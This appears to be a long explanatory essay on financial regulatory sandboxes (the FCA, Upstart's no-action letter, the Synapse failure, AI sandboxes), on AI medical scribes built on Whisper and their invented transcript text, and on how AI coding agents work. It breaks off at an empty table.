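The FCA set out its plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report to the Treasury. A firm had to meet five criteria. Its product had to be meant for financial services, differ significantly from products already on sale and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm also had to need a live test and to have studied the relevant rules and risks beforehand.

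A case officer then agrees the details of the test with each firm admitted. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* suggest three to six months and a strict limit on the number of customers. Ordinary customers keep their right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and to claim compensation if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. Every plan needs an exit strategy so the firm can stop early without stranding its customers.

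The FCA can adapt the rules in several ways, which the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes:

| Tool | What the firm gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Permission to do regulated business within the agreed test | The firm must apply again to have the restrictions lifted |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's reading of a rule as it applies to the test | The firm still has to comply with the rule |
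| Waiver | Relief from an FCA rule that is too difficult to meet | The FCA cannot waive national or international law |
| No-enforcement letter | A promise that the FCA will not discipline the firm over the test | Customers can still make claims against the firm |

Start-ups mostly needed the first of these. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) also describes safeguards the regulator designed for individual tests. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of its value interest-free. Ten failed sales of £300,000 homes would tie up £2.85 million. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital. Another firm sent out automated financial advice but told customers not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it.

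Today a test normally lasts about six months, and the firm has another three months to submit a final report, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. A firm with restricted authorisation can then apply for full permission.

The sandbox differs greatly from ordinary light regulation, where a firm can launch at any scale without telling anyone. Firms in the sandbox sometimes changed their products to fit existing rules before customers saw them. Several start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance but could not meet the requirements for an insurer, though they could become intermediaries, with an established insurer carrying the risk. The FCA had less influence over private companies. Some banks refused to open accounts for firms in the sandbox, particularly those using digital currencies, and some tests could not go ahead as planned.

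The FCA accepts few applicants into its sandbox. By the end of 2023 it had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27 percent, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report. In 2025 the rate was 13 percent, which would be about a dozen firms, based on its *Innovation Insights* figures.

### Funding after admission

In the first group, 75 percent of firms completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40 percent of the firms that finished had attracted investment. The FCA presented these figures as signs of success, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell from them what the sandbox contributed.

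*How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a VoxEU article by the economist Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors, compares British fintech firms that entered a sandbox with firms that entered later, using data on capital raised from 2014 to mid-2019. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15 percent, or $700,000, more than firms that had yet to enter. The chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 percent.

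Comparing admitted firms with later entrants removes much of the selection problem, because the FCA eventually chose both groups. It does not account for timing, since a firm may apply just when it is ready to grow and would have found investors anyway. Cornelli and his co-authors have some evidence that the regulator's help mattered, since firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law. But investors may also have treated admission as an endorsement.

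Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate selection from the effect of taking part. They paired each admitted start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth company founded in the same industry and year, and estimated

outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls.

Here β measures how admitted firms differ from their matches in general, and γ measures how they change after entering. Across the 38 pairs, admitted firms raised capital in 17.4 percent of quarters and their matches in 12.8 percent. However, the admitted firms' rate fell from 19.6 percent before entry to 16.2 percent afterwards. The regressions showed no significant change in fundraising or company size after entry, so the FCA seems to have picked firms that were already doing better.

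In the simplest version of the fundraising regression, γ is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli's increase of 3.1 points is well within that range, so this estimate does not refute it. Selection explains some of the gap between admitted firms and others, but how much the sandbox added cannot be determined from the British data.

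After a company entered the sandbox, more high-growth companies started up outside it in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that newcomers learn what the regulator will accept. They mention a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could reasonably expect the same treatment. If this explanation is right, a concession to one firm can become an expectation for a whole industry, although the study counted new companies and did not check whether they copied anything.

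### Customers and rules

There is much less evidence about customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a critical review by an American law professor, notes that independent studies have measured funding and patents but not whether the products benefited anyone other than the firms. Cornelli and his co-authors express a similar reservation about their own work.

The FCA reports some encouraging tests. Customers of a savings app saved significantly more than a comparable control group. A firm sending money to South Africa through a digital currency beat the best alternative price by 5 to 50 percent. These results show that some of the products were useful for a few months, but not that customers did better than they would have if the same firms had gone through normal authorisation. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations which found that regulators could answer most of the questions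 raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated how much staff and money a sandbox would need.

Rules that changed because of a test result are also hard to find. The FCA says tests inform its policy and supervision. One participant, Amplifi, which makes software for clearer financial disclosures, contributed to an FCA consultation and to consumer research. A group of firms is testing stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, ahead of new British rules on cryptoassets. Both examples show officials gathering information, but neither shows a finding that changed their minds.

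Canada provides a clearer example of a sandbox affecting later regulation. Allen summarises the law professor Doug Sarro's research on crypto-asset trading platforms. Provincial regulators gave these platforms special terms in a sandbox and kept using the same tools to oversee them long after the platforms had nominally left. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had caused serious and public harm.

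### Upstart's no-action letter

The United States had a looser arrangement. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending company whose model considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. CFPB staff wrote that they did not currently intend to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to share information about its applications, its decisions and its effect on people with little access to credit. The CFPB stressed that it did not endorse any variable or modelling technique. The letter ran for three years and could be renewed (JD Supra's *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter To Marketplace Lender*).

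In August 2019 the agency published results from Upstart's comparison of its model with a traditional one on its own applicants. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more people, at average annual percentage rates (the yearly cost of a loan, including fees) that were 16 percent lower, equivalent to a drop from 20 percent to 16.8 percent. According to Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019), applicants with FICO scores between 620 and 660, the band that Freddie Mac had marked for closer review in 1995, were about twice as likely to be approved. Approvals rose by 32 percent for applicants under 25 and by 13 percent for those earning less than $50,000.

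Upstart supplied these figures, and the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* says that the agency did not replicate them. The figures also combine the effects of new data and machine learning. A better algorithm using ordinary credit data might have produced much of the gain, so the results cannot show that lenders need to know where applicants went to college.

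Upstart also supplied the fair-lending results, which showed no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the agreed plan. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticised the use of education data, and Upstart then agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax review its model. In 2022 the reviewers reported significant differences in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory alternative. A lender may defend a model with such a gap if it meets a legitimate business need and no comparable alternative does less harm, so the gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination.

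Upstart applied for a new letter in 2020 and received one, but asked the agency to end it in June 2022. According to Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, Upstart cited the agency's changing priorities and the need to keep its own risk models accurate. A letter tied to a particular model is awkward for a lender that keeps changing its model.

By then, banks were lending through Upstart's platform. Upstart (2020) told the agency that each partner could set its own eligibility requirements, loan sizes, fees, rates and target losses, with no rate above 35.99 percent. As with FICO scores, each lender chose its own cutoffs and an outside company calculated the risk. A bank could change many of the default settings but could not rebuild the underlying model.

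### Synapse and the missing money

Synapse's customers were fintech apps, which it connected to banks. It was not part of a sandbox. People who put money into an app such as Yotta often thought of it as a bank account, but partner banks held the money, and Synapse kept track of who owned it. When Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, tens of thousands of people lost access to their savings.

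Much of the money sat in "for benefit of" accounts, in which a bank pools many people's deposits. Suppose a bank holds $900 in such an account, while the intermediary's ledger lists $500 for Ana, $300 for Ben and $300 for Carla. The bank can see that $200 is missing, but cannot tell whether somebody stole it, another bank holds it or the ledger is wrong. It cannot safely pay Ana her $500, because that would leave only $400 for Ben and Carla.

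Synapse's case was harder because several banks served the same apps, and NBC Los Angeles reports that the company had apparently mixed funds among them. The court-appointed trustee was Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). She initially found that the banks held about $180 million of the $265 million owed to customers, according to Banking Dive, which also reports that some 85,000 Yotta customers were locked out. In total, the failure affected more than a hundred thousand people (PYMNTS's *Making Sense of For Benefit Accounts (FBOs) and FinTech’s Future*).

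The accounts in individual customers' names caused far less trouble. In a July 2024 report published by her law firm, McWilliams said she knew of no shortfall in them (Cravath (2024)). The pooled accounts were the problem. The banks eventually paid out most of about $219 million, but $65 million to $95 million remained unaccounted for, and the trustee had no money to investigate further (PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*). The gap seems to have existed before the bankruptcy, though nobody has clearly established its exact size or source (Cravath (2025)).

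Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks holding pooled accounts of this kind keep a record of each customer's balance and reconcile it daily. If another company kept the records, the bank would need direct and continuous access to them.

Upstart had to tell a regulator how it treated applicants, while Synapse operated behind banks, and supervisors saw mainly the banks. The exit plan that the FCA requires covers how to return everyone's money if the business stops, which Synapse left unresolved. But a sandbox might not have prevented Synapse's failure. Part of the trouble came from moving customers and funds among several banks, so a six-month test with one bank and a few hundred customers could have gone well.

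### Sandboxes for AI

The FCA now runs two schemes for AI. In AI Live Testing, firms that are ready to use AI in real markets work with the regulator and a technical partner, Advai (FCA). Its second cohort has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group (Jones (2026), in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*). Their projects include credit score advice and money-laundering detection. Tests should end by the close of 2026, and an evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027 (The Paypers (2026), *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme*). The participants are very different from the start-ups of 2016. Large supervised companies are testing AI themselves, so these products may never go through a lightly regulated stage.

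The other scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data and computing tools for earlier-stage experiments. Its second group has access until 31 December 2026, and the FCA warns on its *Supercharged Sandbox* page that taking part does not imply approval of a product. The FCA has announced that Anthropic provides participants with its Claude models and its coding tool. A start-up that builds its prototype on Claude may still use Claude when it sells to banks, which would then have another supplier to oversee. The scheme is too recent to show whether this happens.

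The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox or share one with other states. Firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act, but remain liable for damage. They can also use the exit report from their test as evidence that they comply with the Act.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) postponed several deadlines:

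| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| At least one national AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as in credit or hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Originally, the sandboxes and the first set of high-risk rules were due on the same day. Now a country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will have four months before those rules apply, which is too short for a test of the usual British length. The EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)).

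In the United States, Utah has allowed companies to negotiate temporary relief from state rules on AI since 2024, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows tests of up to 36 months. Congress has considered broader versions. A 2024 Senate bill would have let financial firms experiment with AI in a sandbox. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would allow two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for a total of up to ten years. A ten-year waiver would be much harder to end than a six-month test because of lock-in.

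### Learning early and getting attached

The best argument for sandboxes is that they address Collingridge's dilemma by giving officials information about a product while it still has few customers and is easy to change. The legal scholar Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, argues that legislation is too slow for AI. The EU drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly. The FCA learned from its early tests, for example, that volatile prices and a shortage of exchanges limited money transfers through digital currencies.

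Allen replies that officials learn from a skewed sample, because firms that already comply have no need to apply and firms that think the law does not cover them will not bother. She also worries that a regulator becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms it has chosen, partly because it relies on them for information and partly because their failure would reflect badly on its judgment. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* raises a similar concern from a free-market position, warning of favouritism and of consumer confusion about which products are reliable. It recommends admitting as many qualified firms as possible, possibly through industry groups. Admitting more firms would make entry less of a privilege, but each firm would get less attention from a case officer, and close attention is much of what distinguishes a sandbox from light regulation.

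The FCA is evidently aware of the problem, since it tells applicants not to seek endorsement, but the warning may have little effect if investors treat admission as an endorsement anyway. There is little direct evidence that regulators are more lenient with firms they have admitted, and Sarro's Canadian study comes closest. Publishing failed tests as prominently as successful ones, and having different staff decide on full authorisation, would make such favouritism easier to detect.

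### What outlasts a test

Sandboxes meet the test of earlier use almost by design, because applications, tests and exits are all dated. But a firm with restricted authorisation, supervised by a case officer, is hardly lightly regulated. Upstart is also a doubtful case, because a bank was already making loans through its platform before the 2017 letter.

Transfers are equally easy to trace. A British start-up sells the same product once the FCA lifts its restrictions, and Upstart supplied its model to banks under contract. Neither case shows a feature that has lost its purpose. Education data might be one if ordinary credit data predicted repayment just as well, but the published results do not separate the effects of the two. Banks could also have kept their existing models, and according to Upstart's own figures they had a good reason to switch.

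Individual accounts were a feasible alternative to pooled ones, since Synapse's partner banks held both. But brokers and other intermediaries had pooled customers' money long before fintech companies did, so the banks accepted a familiar type of account and let a new kind of company keep the only full list of owners.

The special terms for Canadian crypto platforms meet the tests better than any of these products do. Regulators wrote the terms for a temporary trial and kept them after it nominally ended, although ordinary securities rules were available. In this case, the regulators' own practice carried over. The main rival explanation is that crypto platforms fitted the ordinary rules so badly that officials would have written special terms even without a sandbox.

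## AI transcription in medicine: general-purpose speech models in the clinic

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinician's note. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, which would help explain the appeal of scribes. American hospitals could start using them without customer limits or exit plans like those in a regulatory sandbox. At least two suppliers used Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released for general use in September 2022.

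### From conversation to signed note

Doctors have dictated notes to computers for decades. Dictation software writes down what a doctor deliberately says to it, but an AI scribe has to follow a conversation and select what belongs in the record, so it can leave things out, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against judging scribes by evidence from older speech recognition.

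A phone or microphone records the appointment, and software separates speech from other sounds and one speaker from another. A speech model turns the audio into text. A language model then uses the transcript to draft a note under the usual headings, and the clinician edits and signs it. Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking metoprolol, and the speech model writes the name of another drug. The language model will probably produce a tidy sentence about the wrong drug, which is harder to spot than a garbled transcript.

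Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, described how it chose its speech model in Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023). It compared several products by their word error rate, the usual measure for general speech recognition:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

If a model gets one drug name wrong in a 20-word sentence, its word error rate is only 5 percent. Nabla therefore also measured the share of medical terms that a model got wrong. In this example, that share would be 100 percent if the drug name was the only medical term in the sentence.

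| English tests | Word error rate, everyday sentences | Medical terms wrong, medical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| Whisper large v2 | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| Whisper after Nabla's extra training | 10.2% | 19.6% |

Azure did better than the original Whisper on medical terms, but Nabla built on Whisper because OpenAI had already trained it on 680,000 hours of speech and Nabla could train it further. Nabla kept Azure for the live transcript and used its own model to correct that transcript. The improved model still got almost one medical term in five wrong. Nabla's employees had dictated the test sentences, which were chosen for their medical vocabulary, so the error rate in real appointments may differ.

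### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper's most troubling fault was adding whole sentences that nobody had spoken, which neither measure was designed to detect. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested the model in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short clips from a research archive of interviews. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group.

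The researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they looked for passages that had changed and were longer than the human transcript, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same in both runs.

Those clips produced 312 faulty transcripts over the two runs, and the researchers judged 38 percent of them harmful. Some added violence, and others added false names, relationships or illnesses. Some imitated a video presenter, as when Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after one speaker's retelling of Cinderella.

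Pauses seem to have been part of the cause. Stretches without speech made up 41 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15 percent of the control group's. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the aphasia group's clips and 1.2 percent of the control group's. In a logistic regression that controlled for the number of words and the speaker's characteristics, the coefficient for the share of a clip without speech was 0.951, so going from 15 to 41 percent multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28.

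OpenAI's description of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offers a likely explanation. Whisper predicts the next word from its general knowledge of language while it transcribes the audio. When there is little speech to transcribe, it presumably relies mostly on prediction. Medical appointments also have stretches with little speech, for example while a doctor examines the patient or types.

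OpenAI quickly reduced how often Whisper invented text. When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They found none in systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But they had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, and they did not report how often the other systems invented text on other clips.

### Hospitals and suppliers respond

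In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based scribe, which Nabla estimated had handled 7 million visits. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reported that another supplier, Hint Health, had connected its product directly to OpenAI's Whisper service. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains such as decision-making. Microsoft's catalogue entry for cloud customers, *openai-whisper-large*, recommends only "caution" in such domains.

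Burke and Schellmann also interviewed engineers who had found invented text at rates far above 1.4 percent. One researcher found it in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected. These people were describing their own recordings, which are not a representative sample. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the investigation and the study are not fully independent. Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence, though such a case would be hard to find because appointments are confidential.

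Nabla replied that its product was no longer ordinary Whisper. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau explain that the company spent three years and $5 million on the problem and retrained the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical appointments. A language model also splits each draft note into facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's background. This check can catch a sentence the language model made up, but it is much less likely to catch one the speech model made up, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

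Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the 187 clips and found no invented text. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI's Whisper had invented text in only 12 of the clips ten months earlier. New recordings of real appointments would be a better test.

Later research suggests that the problem is neither solved nor unique to Whisper. A 2025 study by Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech, according to a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9 percent on another set of such recordings. They cut this to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity, which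 slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech models produced text for 25 to 36 percent of the noise files. These figures are not error rates for medical notes, because the recordings contained no speech and an AI scribe can filter out stretches without speech before transcription.

Studies of finished notes are more relevant, but they are small. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI notes from an orthopaedic office. Five of the six mixed background words or fragments of conversation into important parts of the note, and the other repeated a three-word phrase that nobody had said. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists report that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. The paper also describes a draft with the line "Advice: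 continue chemotherapy", after a patient had talked about earlier cancer treatment. A doctor would probably notice the plant care error, but the chemotherapy line is more worrying because it looks like something a doctor might write.

Clinicians' own notes have faults too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one AI note and one clinician's note on the same appointment. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94).

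### The randomised trials

Three randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026 measured the effects of AI scribes on clinicians. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial that introduced a scribe from the company Abridge in three waves. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial in which each clinician tried two products.

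| Trial | Clinicians | Time spent on notes | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 | 9.5% less with Nabla than with usual methods; no significant change with DAX | Modest improvements in stress and exhaustion scores with both |
| Wisconsin | 66 | About 22 minutes a day less | Less exhaustion; no significant change in professional fulfilment |
| Crossover | 160 | 3.2 minutes a day less with one scribe than with the other | Lower burnout scores with both, but no usual-care group |

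The Wisconsin time saving and the fulfilment result come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. In that trial, 56.1 percent of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe, and 35.4 percent did with it. Time working outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations.

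UCLA's physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the 9.5 percent saving is an average over all their notes and came entirely from those visits, the scribe cut the time per note in those visits by about a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5). But physicians chose when to use it, and probably chose visits where they expected it to help.

Larger studies without random assignment also found modest savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* found that the 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic centres spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to colleagues who did not. Clinicians often believe they save more. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most reported saving hours a week, but computer logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day. A researcher on the five-centre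 study told Mass General Brigham that savings of this size probably cannot fully explain the changes in burnout. Clinicians may find it a relief to type less while a patient is talking, even if their working day is no shorter.

Singapore General Hospital built its own AI scribe. In a study there, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan (2026) reports that doctors made eye contact for 77 percent of the consultation with the scribe and 70 percent without it, while consultations stayed about the same length. The study included only nine clinicians.

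The trials provide much less evidence about errors. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In the Wisconsin trial, a language model gave 7,966 notes an average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5, but it may have missed the kinds of mistake that other language models make.

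None of the three trials included missed diagnoses, prescribing errors or patients' health among its main outcomes, and none measured how carefully clinicians read the drafts. The trials also provide little evidence about speakers like those in *Careless Whisper*, since 98 percent of patients in the Wisconsin data preferred to speak English and that trial did not single out people with speech impairments. A scribe that saves a doctor 20 minutes of typing is clearly useful, but the benefit is less certain if some of the time saved comes from reading less carefully.

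### Where medical-device rules begin

AI that reads scans normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before American hospitals can buy it. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, counted 1,247 AI devices on the agency's list in December 2025, 956 of them for radiology. About 94 percent came through a route that requires a product to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

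Scribes have largely avoided this process because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which predates them, excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative support, including billing. Another covers electronic patient records if, among other conditions, the software does not interpret the records to diagnose or treat disease. Suppliers present scribes as documentation tools whose output a clinician checks, so the FDA has not generally required suppliers to show how often their scribes invent text.

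The Act also excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

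The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain when climbing stairs. A scribe that records this, or the doctor's remark that it is probably angina, is documenting. If the doctor says nothing and the scribe adds "likely angina, consider a stress test", it has made a recommendation. It might still fall outside device rules if it showed the doctor the patient's words and the guideline behind the suggestion. A scribe that diagnosed disease from the sound of the patient's voice would probably fall under those rules, because it would be analysing a signal.

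Suggesting billing codes can be administrative or diagnostic work. Turning a doctor's written diagnosis of angina into the matching code is administrative, but suggesting a code for heart failure, which the doctor never mentioned, is in effect suggesting a diagnosis, whatever the supplier calls the feature. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann found that the final billing diagnosis matched the documentation better with AI notes, which scored 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94 for clinicians' own notes. Better documentation could also support higher bills, and the score does not measure whether patients were undercharged before or overcharged afterwards.

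Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, a tool that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. Suppliers need to register summarising scribes with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, in the lowest risk class or above. In the lowest class, manufacturers declare their own compliance, so registration does not mean that an official has tested the product. NHS organisations must also assess the clinical risks before using a scribe.

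Under European Union law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device, but software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is, and it generally needs assessment by an independent body. An AI scribe that writes summaries could fit either description, so its legal status can depend on how the supplier words its claims. The AI Act is due to add duties for high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028.

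In all three systems, a new feature can change a product's status even if the underlying speech model stays the same. Hospitals may not notice straight away. Afshar and Baumann caution that the supplier controls the scribe and can update it without warning, so their team checked usage data over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts.

### The defaults that stayed

Nabla's published accounts make it possible to compare a general-purpose model with its clinical version:

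| Element | General use | Nabla's clinical product |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whisper | Whisper with further training |
| Training data | 680,000 hours of general speech | The same, plus 7,000 hours of medical appointments |
| Error measure | Word error rate | Also the share of medical terms wrong |
| Output | Transcript | Note checked against the transcript |
| Audio | Varies by product | Deleted unless the clinician, the employer's policy and the patient allow storage |
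| Review | Left to the user | Clinician edits and approves the note |

This was a substantial adaptation. The base model and its training remained most clearly, since the medical recordings amount to only about 1 percent of the original training hours. A base model's defects can carry over to models built on it, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

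The practice of deleting audio seems less likely to have come from office use, since many meeting-transcription products keep the recording so that users can replay it. Nabla cites clinicians' concerns about ethics and privacy, which are good reasons in medicine. But once the audio is deleted, nobody can compare a disputed note with the conversation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

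Light review also comes from medicine itself, where some doctors sent out letters marked "dictated but not read" long before AI scribes. Nabla told the Associated Press that clinicians had to "quickly edit and approve" notes, and that even this requirement could change. It later put more emphasis on review, saying that the doctor checks the note soon after the visit, while the memory is fresh. General-purpose chatbots may have made people more willing to accept fluent drafts, but none of the studies measured this.

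Whisper was available for general use before Nabla put its own version into a medical scribe, and Nabla's engineers documented the transfer. Speech recognition itself did not come to medicine this way, because doctors had dictation software long before Whisper. Whisper's tendency to invent sentences is the best candidate for a feature that remained after the reason for it was gone. Guessing words from context helps a model transcribe noisy recordings, and "thank you for watching" is a reasonable guess at the end of an online video. In a doctor's office, the same tendency can put false statements into a record. But there is no published evidence that it survived Nabla's retraining and affected patients' notes.

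Hospitals had alternatives to Whisper. Azure made fewer errors on medical terms than Whisper did before retraining, and hospitals could employ people to write notes, though this was expensive. Wisconsin's health system reports saving $4.4 million after cutting the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35. Hospitals can also build their own AI scribe or adopt an open-source one, such as the scribe described in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026). But a scribe that hospitals build themselves may still use general-purpose AI. Singapore's runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o without medical fine-tuning, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

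Whisper's better performance explains much of Nabla's choice. After retraining, it beat the commercial products Nabla had tested. Part of that advantage came from 680,000 hours of general speech, which a company serving only hospitals would have struggled to collect. In the UCLA trial, physicians reported inaccuracies about equally often with Nabla and with DAX, which comes from Nuance, a company with a long history in medical dictation. That history did not give DAX an obvious advantage, but the comparison is rough and cannot isolate the speech models, because both products also use large language models to write the notes.

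## AI agents: settings and connections fixed in software work

An AI scribe drafts a note and waits for a clinician to sign it, whereas an AI agent can act on what it has written, for example by changing a file, running a program or sending a request to another company's computer. Software developers were among the first to give agents long tasks, so suppliers chose many of the early settings with developers in mind. Hospitals and insurers can now buy the same agents.

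### The working cycle

An agent repeats a short cycle. A language model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then selects a tool, such as a file editor or a web search. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The cycle continues until the model marks the task as finished, or a person or a preset limit stops it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that refunds the wrong amount of sales tax. The agent searches the code for the refund calculation, opens the file and changes a line. It then runs the shop's tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. Two fail because the change broke partial refunds. The agent reads the error messages, edits the line again and reruns the tests. When they all pass, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code, for a colleague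 to approve.

Programming suits this cycle especially well. Schieferdecker describes how tests, which used to come at the end of development, become continuous feedback that agents use to decide what to do next. Developers also keep every earlier version of their files and can restore one in seconds. In most companies, no outside authority has to approve a change before it goes live. By contrast, letters to patients and decisions on insurance claims have no test suite, and nobody can undo them once the recipient has acted on them.

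### Adoption by industry

Official surveys mostly cover AI of any kind, not agents in particular. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and since November 2025 has asked whether they use AI "in any business function". Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives results by sector for May, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports newer ones from December. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, uses the same survey to track health care. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, asks businesses similar questions.

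| Source and date | Sector | Share using AI | All businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
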